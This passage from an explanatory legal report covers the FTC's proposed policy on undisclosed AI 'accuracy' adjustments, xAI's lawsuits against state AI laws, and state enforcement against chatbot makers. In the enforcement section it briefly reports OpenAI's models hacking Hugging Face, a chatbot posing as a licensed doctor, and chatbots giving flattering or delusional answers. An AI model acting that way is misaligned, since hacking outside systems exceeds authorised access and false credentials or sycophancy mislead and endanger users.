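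Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, requires the employer to tell applicants that it uses the tool and to explain rejections. The law does not expressly require either company to tell applicants why the vendor changed the model, but the attorney general's final rules could add detail.

| What the companies do | Possible objection under the FTC's theory | Possible objection under SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
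| Vendor hides the adjustment from the employer | Deceptive, if the tool no longer matches the advertising | Incomplete documents, if the lost accuracy counts as a known limitation |
| Employer doesn't tell applicants about the tool at all | Deceptive, if applicants would expect unadjusted scores | Breach of the duty to give notice |
| Employer gives the required notices but omits the adjustment | Same as above | Probably none |
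| Both companies disclose the adjustment clearly | Probably none | None, if the employer also meets its other duties |

SB 26-189 doesn't require the vendor to adjust the model, because it leaves discrimination to existing law. Colorado's 2024 act came closer to requiring an adjustment because it imposed a duty of care, but the legislature replaced it in May.

The FTC acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had "materially revised" the law but said that the new version "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasoned that developers might still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products, and might alter their models to reduce that risk.

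This shows at most that the law gives companies an incentive to adjust their models. Other discrimination laws, including federal ones, do the same. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), federal law has required employers to justify hiring tests that disproportionately exclude applicants of one race. If creating such an incentive were enough to conflict with Section 5, federal employment law would conflict with it too.

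Disclosure would solve most of the problem in this example. The vendor could explain on its product page and in the documents it gives employers that it reduced the weight of work gaps to narrow the difference between men's and women's pass rates, and that this lowered accuracy from 80% to 78% in its tests. It would also have to stop claiming to be the most accurate, unless that was still true. The employer could add a sentence about the adjustment to the notice that Colorado already requires. SB 26-189 doesn't forbid any of these steps.

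It is less clear how much detail would satisfy the FTC. The commission says that a disclosure "buried in terms of service" may not be enough, and that disclosures must be more prominent the further a model departs from what people expect. Arnold & Porter could not tell whether a general statement would suffice, such as one saying that a system's outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law. A vendor that gave the figures above would be more likely to satisfy the FTC.

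Disclosing an illegal adjustment also doesn't make it legal. If the vendor had added points to women's scores, the employer could have violated the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids adjusting employment test scores based on sex or race.

### The case for and against the proposal

The comment period closed on July 31. The FTC's underlying concern had some support, even among opponents of the proposal. Sayyed agreed that consumers deserve to know when a company has designed an AI system to pursue aims they wouldn't expect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, wrote in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems was becoming a consumer protection issue. Arnold & Porter expected some companies to welcome the theory because it could give them a federal argument against state laws.

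The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) led a comment by 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's. They agreed that companies should answer for what they say about their models, but urged the FTC not to adopt the statement. They argued that developers already shape every model by choosing its training data and fine-tuning it, so no neutral output exists for a state law to distort, and that adjusting a model to comply with discrimination law does not make it less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center, in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, also disputed that correcting bias reduces accuracy.

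Correcting an error in a model can make it both fairer and more accurate, but some adjustments reduce accuracy, as in the second version of the hiring example. The attorneys general therefore overstate their case. The FTC makes the opposite mistake when it treats steps to reduce unequal results as likely distortions. A vendor could find out whether an adjustment makes a particular tool less accurate by testing the tool before and after the change.

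Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation made a broader version of this objection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). They accepted that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that makes medical diagnoses, since someone can check the results. They found the idea less clear for judging job applicants and incoherent for a language model's behavior as a whole. The FTC's best answer is that it would require only honesty about the aims a company had deliberately built in, not perfect accuracy. That works reasonably well for factual questions, but much less well when someone asks a chatbot for marriage advice, because nobody can say what the undistorted answer would have been.

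The attorneys general and the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including discrimination law, so an adjustment made to comply shouldn't surprise them. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cited a poll in which 75% of respondents supported making companies prove that AI used for decisions on jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate.

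The FTC would reply that a company's advertising shapes what its customers expect, and that customers can't account for a change they don't know about. Both points have some force. An employer may well expect its vendor to follow discrimination law but still want to know if doing so made the scores less accurate. The poll shows that people want companies to prevent discrimination, but it doesn't show what buyers think a particular product does.

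EPIC added that a company could violate Section 5 by failing to fix a biased system. The FTC had brought such a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, finding that its facial recognition system had especially harmed women and Black, Asian and Latino customers. That case rested largely on the ban on unfair practices, while the 2026 proposal takes no position on unfairness. A vendor that dropped its bias testing to please the current commission might therefore face a case from a later one.

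Public Knowledge and its allies objected to the proposal on free-speech grounds, comparing it to a federal policy making newspapers change their editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer if they put ideology before accuracy. They warned that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety. Some supporters of federal preemption objected too. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"*, agreed with the FTC that the patchwork of state laws was a problem and that Colorado had overstepped. But they distinguished a government requiring an ideology from a company choosing one for its own product, which they considered protected speech.

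Arnold & Porter expected the FTC to reply that it was policing misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That argument is stronger for hiring software, where the dispute would be about a vendor's performance claims, than for a chatbot's answers to political questions. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, drew a related distinction between uses of AI models that are protected speech and uses that are not.

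The FTC's choice of examples weakens its reply. It lists "equity" and "left-wing ideology" among its suspect aims but exempts cybersecurity limits, without explaining why consumers would expect those limits and not the others. Sayyed recommended that the FTC apply the same standard to every undisclosed aim or give evidence for treating some differently. Either change would make the statement easier to defend in court.

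EPIC and the attorneys general argued that only Congress or the courts can displace a state law. The FTC would say, fairly, that it is only explaining the effect of a statute Congress has already passed, but in that case the statement adds no legal force to the argument for preemption. Sayyed recommended replacing the discussion of preemption with a sentence saying that compliance with state law is no defense to deception.

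The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether.

### What lawyers told companies to do about it

The advice was mostly about advertising, records and disclosure. A note from the law firm Steptoe, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), suggested that companies consider whether their public claims about accuracy match what they designed their models to do. BCLP recommended carefully reviewing AI tools, algorithms and disclosures to make sure the AI does not generate false or misleading claims. This advice would be sensible even if the FTC dropped the proposal, since a false claim about a product can violate Section 5 regardless.

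The hiring tool's vendor would first find every place where it promises accuracy, including sales presentations and the documents it gives employers. It would then compare those promises with tests of the current version, because a claim that was true at launch may no longer be true after an update.

Steptoe also advised companies to document their competing objectives and their decisions about steering a model. A useful record would include what the vendor changed and why, and test results from before and after the change. It would help the vendor write an accurate disclosure and give employers the documents that Colorado requires. The reason for the change would not excuse deception, because motive is no defense under Section 5.

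Such a record can also be used against the vendor. If an internal memo records that the vendor gave up two percentage points of accuracy to reduce legal risk, while its website still advertises the most accurate ranking available, the FTC could use the memo to show that the vendor knew its advertising was wrong. The vendor should correct the website when it releases the adjusted model.

Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes the FTC's standard as repeated, clear and conspicuous disclosure that a system puts certain aims ahead of what users ask for or expect. The vendor could put the explanation on the product page and again where recruiters see the scores.

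The employer depends on the vendor for all of this. Arnold & Porter warned that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model for its own customers could face enforcement even if it has little control over how the model works. Before buying the tool, an employer could ask the vendor whether it has adjusted the scores to reduce differences between groups, and require the vendor to report later changes.

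## What happened when companies challenged state AI laws in court?

xAI filed the main company lawsuits against state AI laws, suing the attorneys general of California in December 2025, Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July 2026. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have struck down any of the three laws. Judges in California and Minnesota refused to block those states' laws while the cases continued. Colorado agreed to hold off enforcing its law, and the agreement also protects many other companies.

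### The Colorado act that never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, in May 2024. It covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in consequential decisions such as hiring or lending. It would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintended unequal effects. Deployers would also have had to run a risk management program, carry out impact assessments and tell people when a system was involved in a decision about them, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). The assessments would have been annual, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

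Attorney General Phil Weiser shared Polis's doubts about the act, and both warned that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The software company Palantir told investors that complying might be "difficult, onerous, and costly", as the Denver Gazette reported in *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). In March 2026, Polis proposed dropping the act's bias audits and relying on notices instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

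xAI sued on April 9, 82 days before the act was due to start. In its complaint, xAI (2026) argued that AI must seek objective truth and that whoever controls the leading models could quietly change what people accept as true. It claimed that Colorado would force it to alter the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that the act was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and denied people equal protection of the laws.

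### The equal protection claim

The Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. According to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page, he relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets the federal government join any equal protection case that the U.S. attorney general certifies as important to the public. The department could use that law only because xAI had already made an equal protection claim. Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's complaint did not discuss the Colorado act's effects on other states, although President Trump had told the Task Force to use that argument.

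The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause limits how states may treat different groups, and courts are especially suspicious of distinctions based on race. The department argued that Colorado's act required and authorized discrimination.

The department argued that the act can compel companies to discriminate because it covers unintended effects. AI systems will inevitably produce some disparities between groups, the department said, and a company that fears liability will adjust its system until they disappear. If the company does this by treating people differently by race or sex, the state has in effect pushed it to discriminate.

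The Supreme Court took a similar worry seriously in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The Court held that the city had unlawfully discriminated by race because it lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for the exam's unequal effects if it had kept the results. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would one day have to decide whether laws against unequal effects are compatible with equal protection.

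But Colorado required reasonable care, not equal results, and a company can often narrow a gap in results without considering anyone's race. The Supreme Court also allowed claims based on unequal effects under federal housing law in 2015, while warning that they must not lead to racial quotas. So the department was asking for more than precedent clearly supports. If it won, Illinois's ban on AI that has discriminatory effects in employment would be an obvious next target, and parts of federal employment law would be open to the same objection.

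The argument about authorization concerned an exemption for using AI solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The act did not count this as algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) called the exemption a carveout for "discriminatory algorithms". That description is too broad, because expanding a pool is different from choosing people out of it. An employer that used AI to advertise jobs at more colleges would probably have qualified, while one that used it to give Black applicants higher scores probably would not. Other discrimination laws would have applied to both. A court that found the exemption unconstitutional might have removed only that clause and left employers' other duties in place.

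No court has ruled on either argument, and the replacement law, SB 26-189, omits the duty of care that the department said compelled discrimination.

### Whom Colorado's stay protects

On April 24, Weiser agreed to temporarily pause enforcement, which spared both sides from litigating a law that the legislature was likely to change soon. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the pause on April 27.

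Published accounts disagree about which companies Colorado's agreement not to enforce the act covers. Cooper and colleagues wrote that Weiser had agreed not to enforce it against xAI, and the Denver Gazette found the same promise in an April 24 motion. NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) quotes Brett Shumate, who leads the Justice Department's Civil Division, as writing that Colorado had agreed not to enforce the act "against ANY AI company". The law firms Squire Patton Boggs (2026) and Baker McKenzie also described a general pause in enforcement.

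The text of the order supports the broader reading. The two-page *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) forbids the attorney general to start any enforcement or investigation "for alleged violations of SB24-205", and does not limit this to violations by xAI. The docket shows that the parties filed two joint motions on April 24, first one from xAI and Weiser and then a revised one through the Justice Department. Chung granted the revised motion and denied the original as moot. The promise about xAI alone may come from the original motion, but the order is what binds the attorney general.

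A Denver employer that has never dealt with xAI therefore has the same protection as xAI, but only against the attorney general. A rejected applicant can still sue the employer under ordinary discrimination law.

The stay also covers "any legislation replacing or amending" the act, provided that the new legislation was enacted in Colorado's 2026 session. Lawmakers introduced SB 26-189 four days after the order, and Polis signed it on May 14, a day after the session was due to end. Read very literally, the stay might therefore exclude the bill, but that reading is unlikely to succeed because the parties expected this kind of bill. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) and the legal news site LawFuel say that the stay covers SB 26-189.

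It is less clear whether the stay covers Colorado's new chatbot law. The Colorado Attorney General describes that law as an amendment to the same part of the state code, but it covers a different subject and replaces nothing in the 2024 act, so a chatbot operator would be unwise to rely on the stay.

### What starts and ends the clock

The end of the stay depends on when the attorney general adopts final rules for SB 26-189. xAI then has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block the law while the case is decided. It must also amend its complaint if necessary. The court has no deadline for its ruling. The stay covers violations that occur up to 14 days after that ruling.

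If Weiser adopted the final rules on December 18, 2026, xAI's motion would be due by January 15, 2027. If the court then ruled on April 1, the protected period would end on April 15. The attorney general could pursue an employer that failed to give a notice on April 20, but not one that failed to give a notice on February 10.

Colorado's attorney general probably could not penalize a February violation after April 15, because the order bars enforcement according to when the violation happened. Bloomberg Government likewise reported that violations within the period would be protected from penalties. The law firm McDermott, in *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, describes the stay as a delay in enforcement, which might suggest that he could penalize them later. Waiting until April 15 to prepare would still be risky for an employer, because a judge can usually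 change an interim order and the employer would need notices, trained reviewers and vendor documents ready the next morning.

The stay doesn't postpone SB 26-189, so companies will have to comply from January 1, 2027, even though the attorney general cannot yet bring cases against those that don't.

Weiser's office published a revised draft of the rules on October 6 and kept the January 1 date. The cover letter said Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), he asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of any duties under them. Failing that, he wanted staged deadlines or a chance to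 correct mistakes.

Crenshaw is right that the letter alone is weak protection. The court's stay is stronger while it lasts, but it could end within months.

Technology and banking groups also asked for more time at the October 26 hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

Weiser does not appear to have adopted final rules by early December. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to start on January 1. The court docket, last updated on November 16, had only one new entry since April, a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI's 28-day period had apparently not begun.

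If xAI files, it will need different arguments, because Colorado has repealed the duties that xAI's complaint attacked. A plain notice that software scored an applicant is much harder to portray as state ideology. The order has no provision for what happens if xAI never files, but the state would then probably ask the court to lift the stay.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota's law is much narrower than Colorado's. According to Outlook Business, House File 1606 prohibits website operators, software developers and others from letting people use AI to make fake nude images of identifiable people without their consent. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. Legislators passed the bill by a combined vote of 197 to 1, and it became law on May 7, 2026, effective August 1.

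xAI sued on July 27. It argued that the law was a content-based restriction on speech and so broad that it could cover harmless pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. It also complained about the size of the penalties, calculating that 100,000 images made by its users would cost it $50 billion, according to TechSpot. The company already banned some of the same conduct in its own policies, eWeek noted in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, but breaking its own policy did not expose it to state penalties.

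On July 29, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that would have blocked the law until the court could consider a preliminary injunction. Judge Donovan Frank denied the request on July 31. In his *Order* (Frank, 2026), he wrote that xAI's wait of nearly three months after the governor signed the law "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had told the two sides to try to agree on how to preserve the status quo until a hearing, but they couldn't.

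Frank refused the preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly for the same reason. If xAI had really feared irreparable harm, he wrote, it would have acted more quickly. He also found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", because xAI did not dispute that Minnesota had an interest in curbing such images. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quoted both passages in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

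Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional. MPR News (2026) reported that he called the issues complex and said he would examine them as the case proceeds. xAI could therefore still win the case even without the injunction it requested.

That will be hard, though, because xAI challenged the whole law before the state had enforced it against anyone. xAI therefore has to show that the law's improper applications outweigh its proper ones, not just that it would be unconstitutional when applied to a few swimwear pictures. Minnesota's lawyers argued that xAI had effectively conceded that many applications were proper. The state has also asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because, it argues, xAI lacks standing, meaning the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue. The court put that request on hold on September 1, according to AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v.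 Ellison*.

xAI appealed on the day it lost. The appeal went to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, which had ruled on a similar delay in February. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, challengers wanted to block a Minnesota law against spreading deepfakes of people without their consent shortly before an election. Reason reported the decision in *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court refused because one of the challengers, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, as Bloomberg Law explained in *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

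xAI can fairly reply that it waited 81 days, not 16 months, and that it sued before the law took effect. But it could have sued in May, and it left the judge less than a week to decide a complicated constitutional question. The Eighth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the ban remained in force.

### California's training-data law

xAI's oldest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train their systems. The company sued in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, xAI asked the court to stop the state's attorney general from enforcing the law. The court refused, and Cooper and colleagues reported in late April that xAI's appeal was pending before the Ninth Circuit.

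This case could matter to more developers than the Minnesota one, because far more state AI laws require disclosure than ban a particular kind of image. An appeals court might explain how much a state can require an AI developer to disclose, or it could decide the appeal on narrower grounds, as the Eighth Circuit did with Franson's.

The Justice Department had an automatic right to join xAI's Colorado case, but not its Minnesota case, because xAI made only free-speech claims in Minnesota. AI Challenge Watch lists xAI as the only plaintiff in the Minnesota case. The Task Force does not appear to have filed its own lawsuit against a state AI law by early December.

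### What other companies could expect from these cases

| xAI's suit | Time before the law's start date | First results | Who got relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Less than a month | Injunction refused | Nobody |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | 82 days | Agreed stay after 18 days | Every company the act covered |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | 5 days | Emergency order refused after 4 days, injunction after 39 | Nobody |

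The timing of the suits does not fully explain these results. xAI sued Colorado well before the act was due to take effect, but almost two years after Polis signed it. Judge Frank might well have counted that as a longer delay than the one in Minnesota. Chung never had to consider the delay because Colorado agreed to the stay.

State officials' attitudes probably mattered more. Colorado's governor and attorney general had reservations about their state's law, and a replacement was likely within weeks. Minnesota's attorney general strongly defended a popular law against sexual images. The Justice Department supported xAI in both states, so the department's support alone was evidently not enough to get a law paused. Two cases are little evidence, but they suggest that a company hoping for quick relief should first consider whether state officials still support the law.

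Companies that had not sued were lucky in Colorado. In both Colorado and Minnesota, xAI asked the court only to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI. The Supreme Court had also held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges generally may not block a policy for everyone if a narrower order would fully protect the people who sued. Even if xAI had won its injunction in Minnesota, a company running a rival image generator would probably still have faced penalties of $500,000 per violation.

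In Colorado, the general stay ends 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, whichever side wins. If xAI wins an order that protects only itself, the attorney general could start enforcing the law against everyone else. Other companies could cite the favorable ruling, but they would need their own lawsuit, or the state's agreement, to be sure of the same protection.

Companies that had prepared for Colorado's original act could reuse only some of that work, and how much depended partly on where else they operated.

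| Work done for SB 24-205 | Use under SB 26-189 | Use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| List of AI tools and the decisions they affect | Still needed, with a new test for which tools count | Needed for almost any state AI law |
| Notices to applicants and customers | Still needed, but must fit the new rules | A starting point for Illinois and California |
| Technical documents from vendors | Still needed | Helps with California's risk assessments |
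| Annual impact assessments | No longer required | Partly reusable in California |
| Risk management program | No longer required | Can help organize compliance |
| Tests for unequal effects | Not required by this law | Useful in Illinois and for New York City's audit |

A lender that operated only in Colorado and had paid consultants for a full set of impact assessments lost the most. The new act no longer required the assessments, though the lender could still use them to look for violations of ordinary lending discrimination law. A national employer that had done the same work could reuse much of it in California or Illinois.

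A company that had waited would have saved the cost of the assessments. But it could not have known in 2025 which duties the legislature would drop, and it would still have needed the list of tools, the notices and the vendor documents by January 2027. Those were the safest to prepare first, because a company needs them under many versions of an AI law.

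## What exposure did companies face from state enforcers?

In 2026, makers of consumer chatbots faced the most serious state enforcement, and the states relied mainly on laws that weren't written for AI. At least eleven states had sued OpenAI by mid-November. The law also allowed large penalties against ordinary employers and lenders that used decision tools, but they were much less likely to pay them.

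### How an attorney general acts against a company

An investigation often starts with consumer complaints, a news report or a private lawsuit. The attorney general can then demand evidence before suing, a power that most private plaintiffs lack, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*. The usual tool is a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena. *Powers and Duties* (2021), a manual from the National Association of Attorneys General, says many attorneys general can require documents, written answers and sworn statements.

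A state attorney general's civil investigative demand to the vendor of a hiring tool might cover its advertising, test results, complaints from applicants and internal emails about known defects. Receiving a demand doesn't mean the company broke the law, but the law firm Kelley Drye warns in *State Attorney General Civil Investigative Demands* that even partial noncompliance can have serious consequences.

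Companies usually negotiate before they hand anything over. They might ask to shorten the date range, search fewer employees' emails or take more time. *2026 NAAG Spring Consumer Protection Conference* (2026) describes a panel on these talks, with state lawyers from South Carolina, Tennessee and Minnesota and a lawyer from Kelley Drye.

Many investigations end in a settlement without a lawsuit. The company signs an "assurance of discontinuance" or "assurance of voluntary compliance", promising to change its practices and sometimes paying money. Massachusetts settled this way in July 2025 with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had put Black, Hispanic and noncitizen applicants at risk of denials or worse terms by not adequately testing its AI underwriting for unfair results. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to test its models. In 2024, Texas reached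 a similar agreement with Pieces Technologies, which had allegedly exaggerated the accuracy of software it sold to hospitals for summarizing patient records. Pieces paid no penalty but had to describe the product's accuracy honestly.

If the talks fail, the attorney general can sue for penalties, refunds and a court order to change the product. California took about three months to sue OpenAI. In August 2026, it announced an investigation into an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)) and sued on November 16. The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's *It’s the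 Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

### Why older laws reach AI

Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and these laws apply even when the deception comes from software. A lender that unlawfully turns down Black applicants can't escape a discrimination claim by pointing out that software made the decision. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* reported in July 2026 that attorneys general were using consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws instead of new AI statutes.

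States can enforce privacy laws against AI companies within days of the laws taking effect. Kentucky sued the chatbot company Character.AI on January 8, 2026, about a week after the state's general privacy act took effect, accusing it of exploiting children's data, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*. Texas had already used a 2009 biometric data law against Meta over its facial recognition, and Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024.

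In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor, as Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reported. The state didn't need a chatbot statute, because its medical licensing law already prohibited unlicensed practice.

Civil rights law applies to hiring tools in the same way. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a private lawsuit in California, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a software vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools. The next year she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants.

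The federal campaign against state AI laws mostly left these older laws alone. Colorado's agreed stay doesn't cover them, and the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have left them in force. The law firm Benesch argues in *Where AI Regulation Stands Today* (2026) that even many of the new AI laws will be hard to override unless Congress acts, because they rest on the states' traditional powers and address specific harms. That argument applies even more strongly to a general ban on fraud.

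In some cases, however, older laws are harder for the state to use. Failing to send a required notice is itself a violation of Colorado's new law, while under a general consumer protection law the state would have to show that the company's silence was deceptive or unfair. A court might also doubt that a job applicant counts as a consumer. So if a federal statute preempted Colorado's notice rule, an employer that told applicants nothing about its software might face no state claim unless the software discriminated.

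### How states act together

In a multistate action, two or more states voluntarily pool their staff and expertise, as officials explained in Kelley Drye's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023*. The group may include a few states or almost all of them, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). A few states usually form an executive committee, which leads the investigation and negotiates for the rest. Members typically agree to keep shared evidence confidential, so the company may have to produce its documents only once.

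At a NAAG conference, the attorneys general of Illinois and the Northern Mariana Islands raised the concern that executive committees sometimes divide settlement money unfairly (Mondaq's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process*).

A company may prefer a multistate settlement because it can resolve many states' claims at once. Equifax, a credit bureau, settled with 50 attorneys general after hackers stole data on about 147 million people. The National Association of Attorneys General reports that Equifax set up a $425 million fund for consumers, paid the states $175 million and changed its security practices nationwide. A state that doesn't sign such a settlement can still sue.

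On October 14, 2026, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated the suits, shared counsel and used large identical passages in their complaints. Zweifel-Keegan explains that the states sued separately so they could try the cases before local juries. OpenAI therefore has to deal with eight judges and eight schedules, and could win in Idaho but lose in Iowa. Settling with one state wouldn't end the other cases.

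The states could still negotiate a joint settlement. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the 2023 litigation against Meta over children's use of social media involved 42 attorneys general, and that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety in August 2026.

### The main AI cases of 2025 and 2026

| Date | Who acted | Target | Main demand or claim | Known result by early December 2026 |
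|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general | Major AI companies | Stop sexual conversations with children | Letter only |
| November 2025 | 9 states | Greystar, a landlord | Stop using shared private data to set rents | $7 million settlement |
| December 10, 2025 | 42 attorneys general | 13 AI companies | Test chatbots, warn users and plan for recalls | No joint settlement |
| January 8, 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | Harm to children and misuse of their data | Company later entered bankruptcy |
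| January 16, 2026 | California | xAI | Stop sexual deepfakes made with Grok | No settlement announced |
| January 23, 2026 | 35 attorneys general | xAI | Explain how it will stop and remove these images | No settlement announced |
| May 5, 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | Stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor | Company later entered bankruptcy |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI | Harm to children | Pending |
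| August 2026 | 15 states, led by Iowa | OpenAI | Information on the Hugging Face incident | Iowa and others later sued |
| October 14, 2026 | 8 states, separately | OpenAI | False safety claims and harm to users | Pending |
| October 23, 2026 | Texas | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Harmful advice and addictive design | Pending |
| November 16, 2026 | California | OpenAI | Public nuisance and misleading the public | Pending |
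| November 23, 2026 | 42 attorneys general | Character.AI | Block or restrict the sale of users' chats | No ruling reported |

A letter from attorneys general has no legal force, but it can be an early warning. In December 2025, a day before President Trump signed his executive order, attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. They cited several deaths linked to chatbots and asked for commitments by January 16, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They argued that flattering or delusional answers could violate existing duties, such as warning users of risks and not selling defective products (Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025)).

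Kentucky signed that letter and sued Character.AI eight days before the deadline. Five of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October had also signed it. A letter's signatories are therefore a rough guide to which states might sue later, although California and Texas sued without signing.

In January 2026, users repeatedly prompted Grok, xAI's chatbot, to "undress" women and children in pictures. One analysis counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single day, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action From xAI* (2026). California opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter the same week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). A week later, 35 state attorneys general acknowledged that xAI had taken some steps but asked how it would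 remove existing images and suspend the users who made them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *35 State Attorneys General sent letter to xAI* (2026).

Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit blamed its chatbots for a child's suicide. Kentucky filed the first state suit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It sought at least $2,000 per violation. LegalReader reported that the company said it had already gone further than the law requires by removing open-ended chats for users under 18.

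By October, Character.AI was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale, warning that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). The company then planned to auction the platform on December 1, along with chats from more than 21 million accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The first bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer, and the bidder would not have to follow the company's privacy policy. The states point out that the company had told users it did not sell personal information for money (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026)).

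The bankruptcy also shows that a penalty may be worth little against a failing company. States can usually continue enforcement cases during a bankruptcy, but they must collect any money through the bankruptcy court. The first bid in Character.AI's auction was worth $10 million, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Penalties for 5,000 violations in Kentucky alone, at $2,000 each, would equal that bid.

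The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe while knowing it could hurt people. Arizona also alleges that the chatbot gives unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice. Montana relies on its privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online, and Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adds safeguards.

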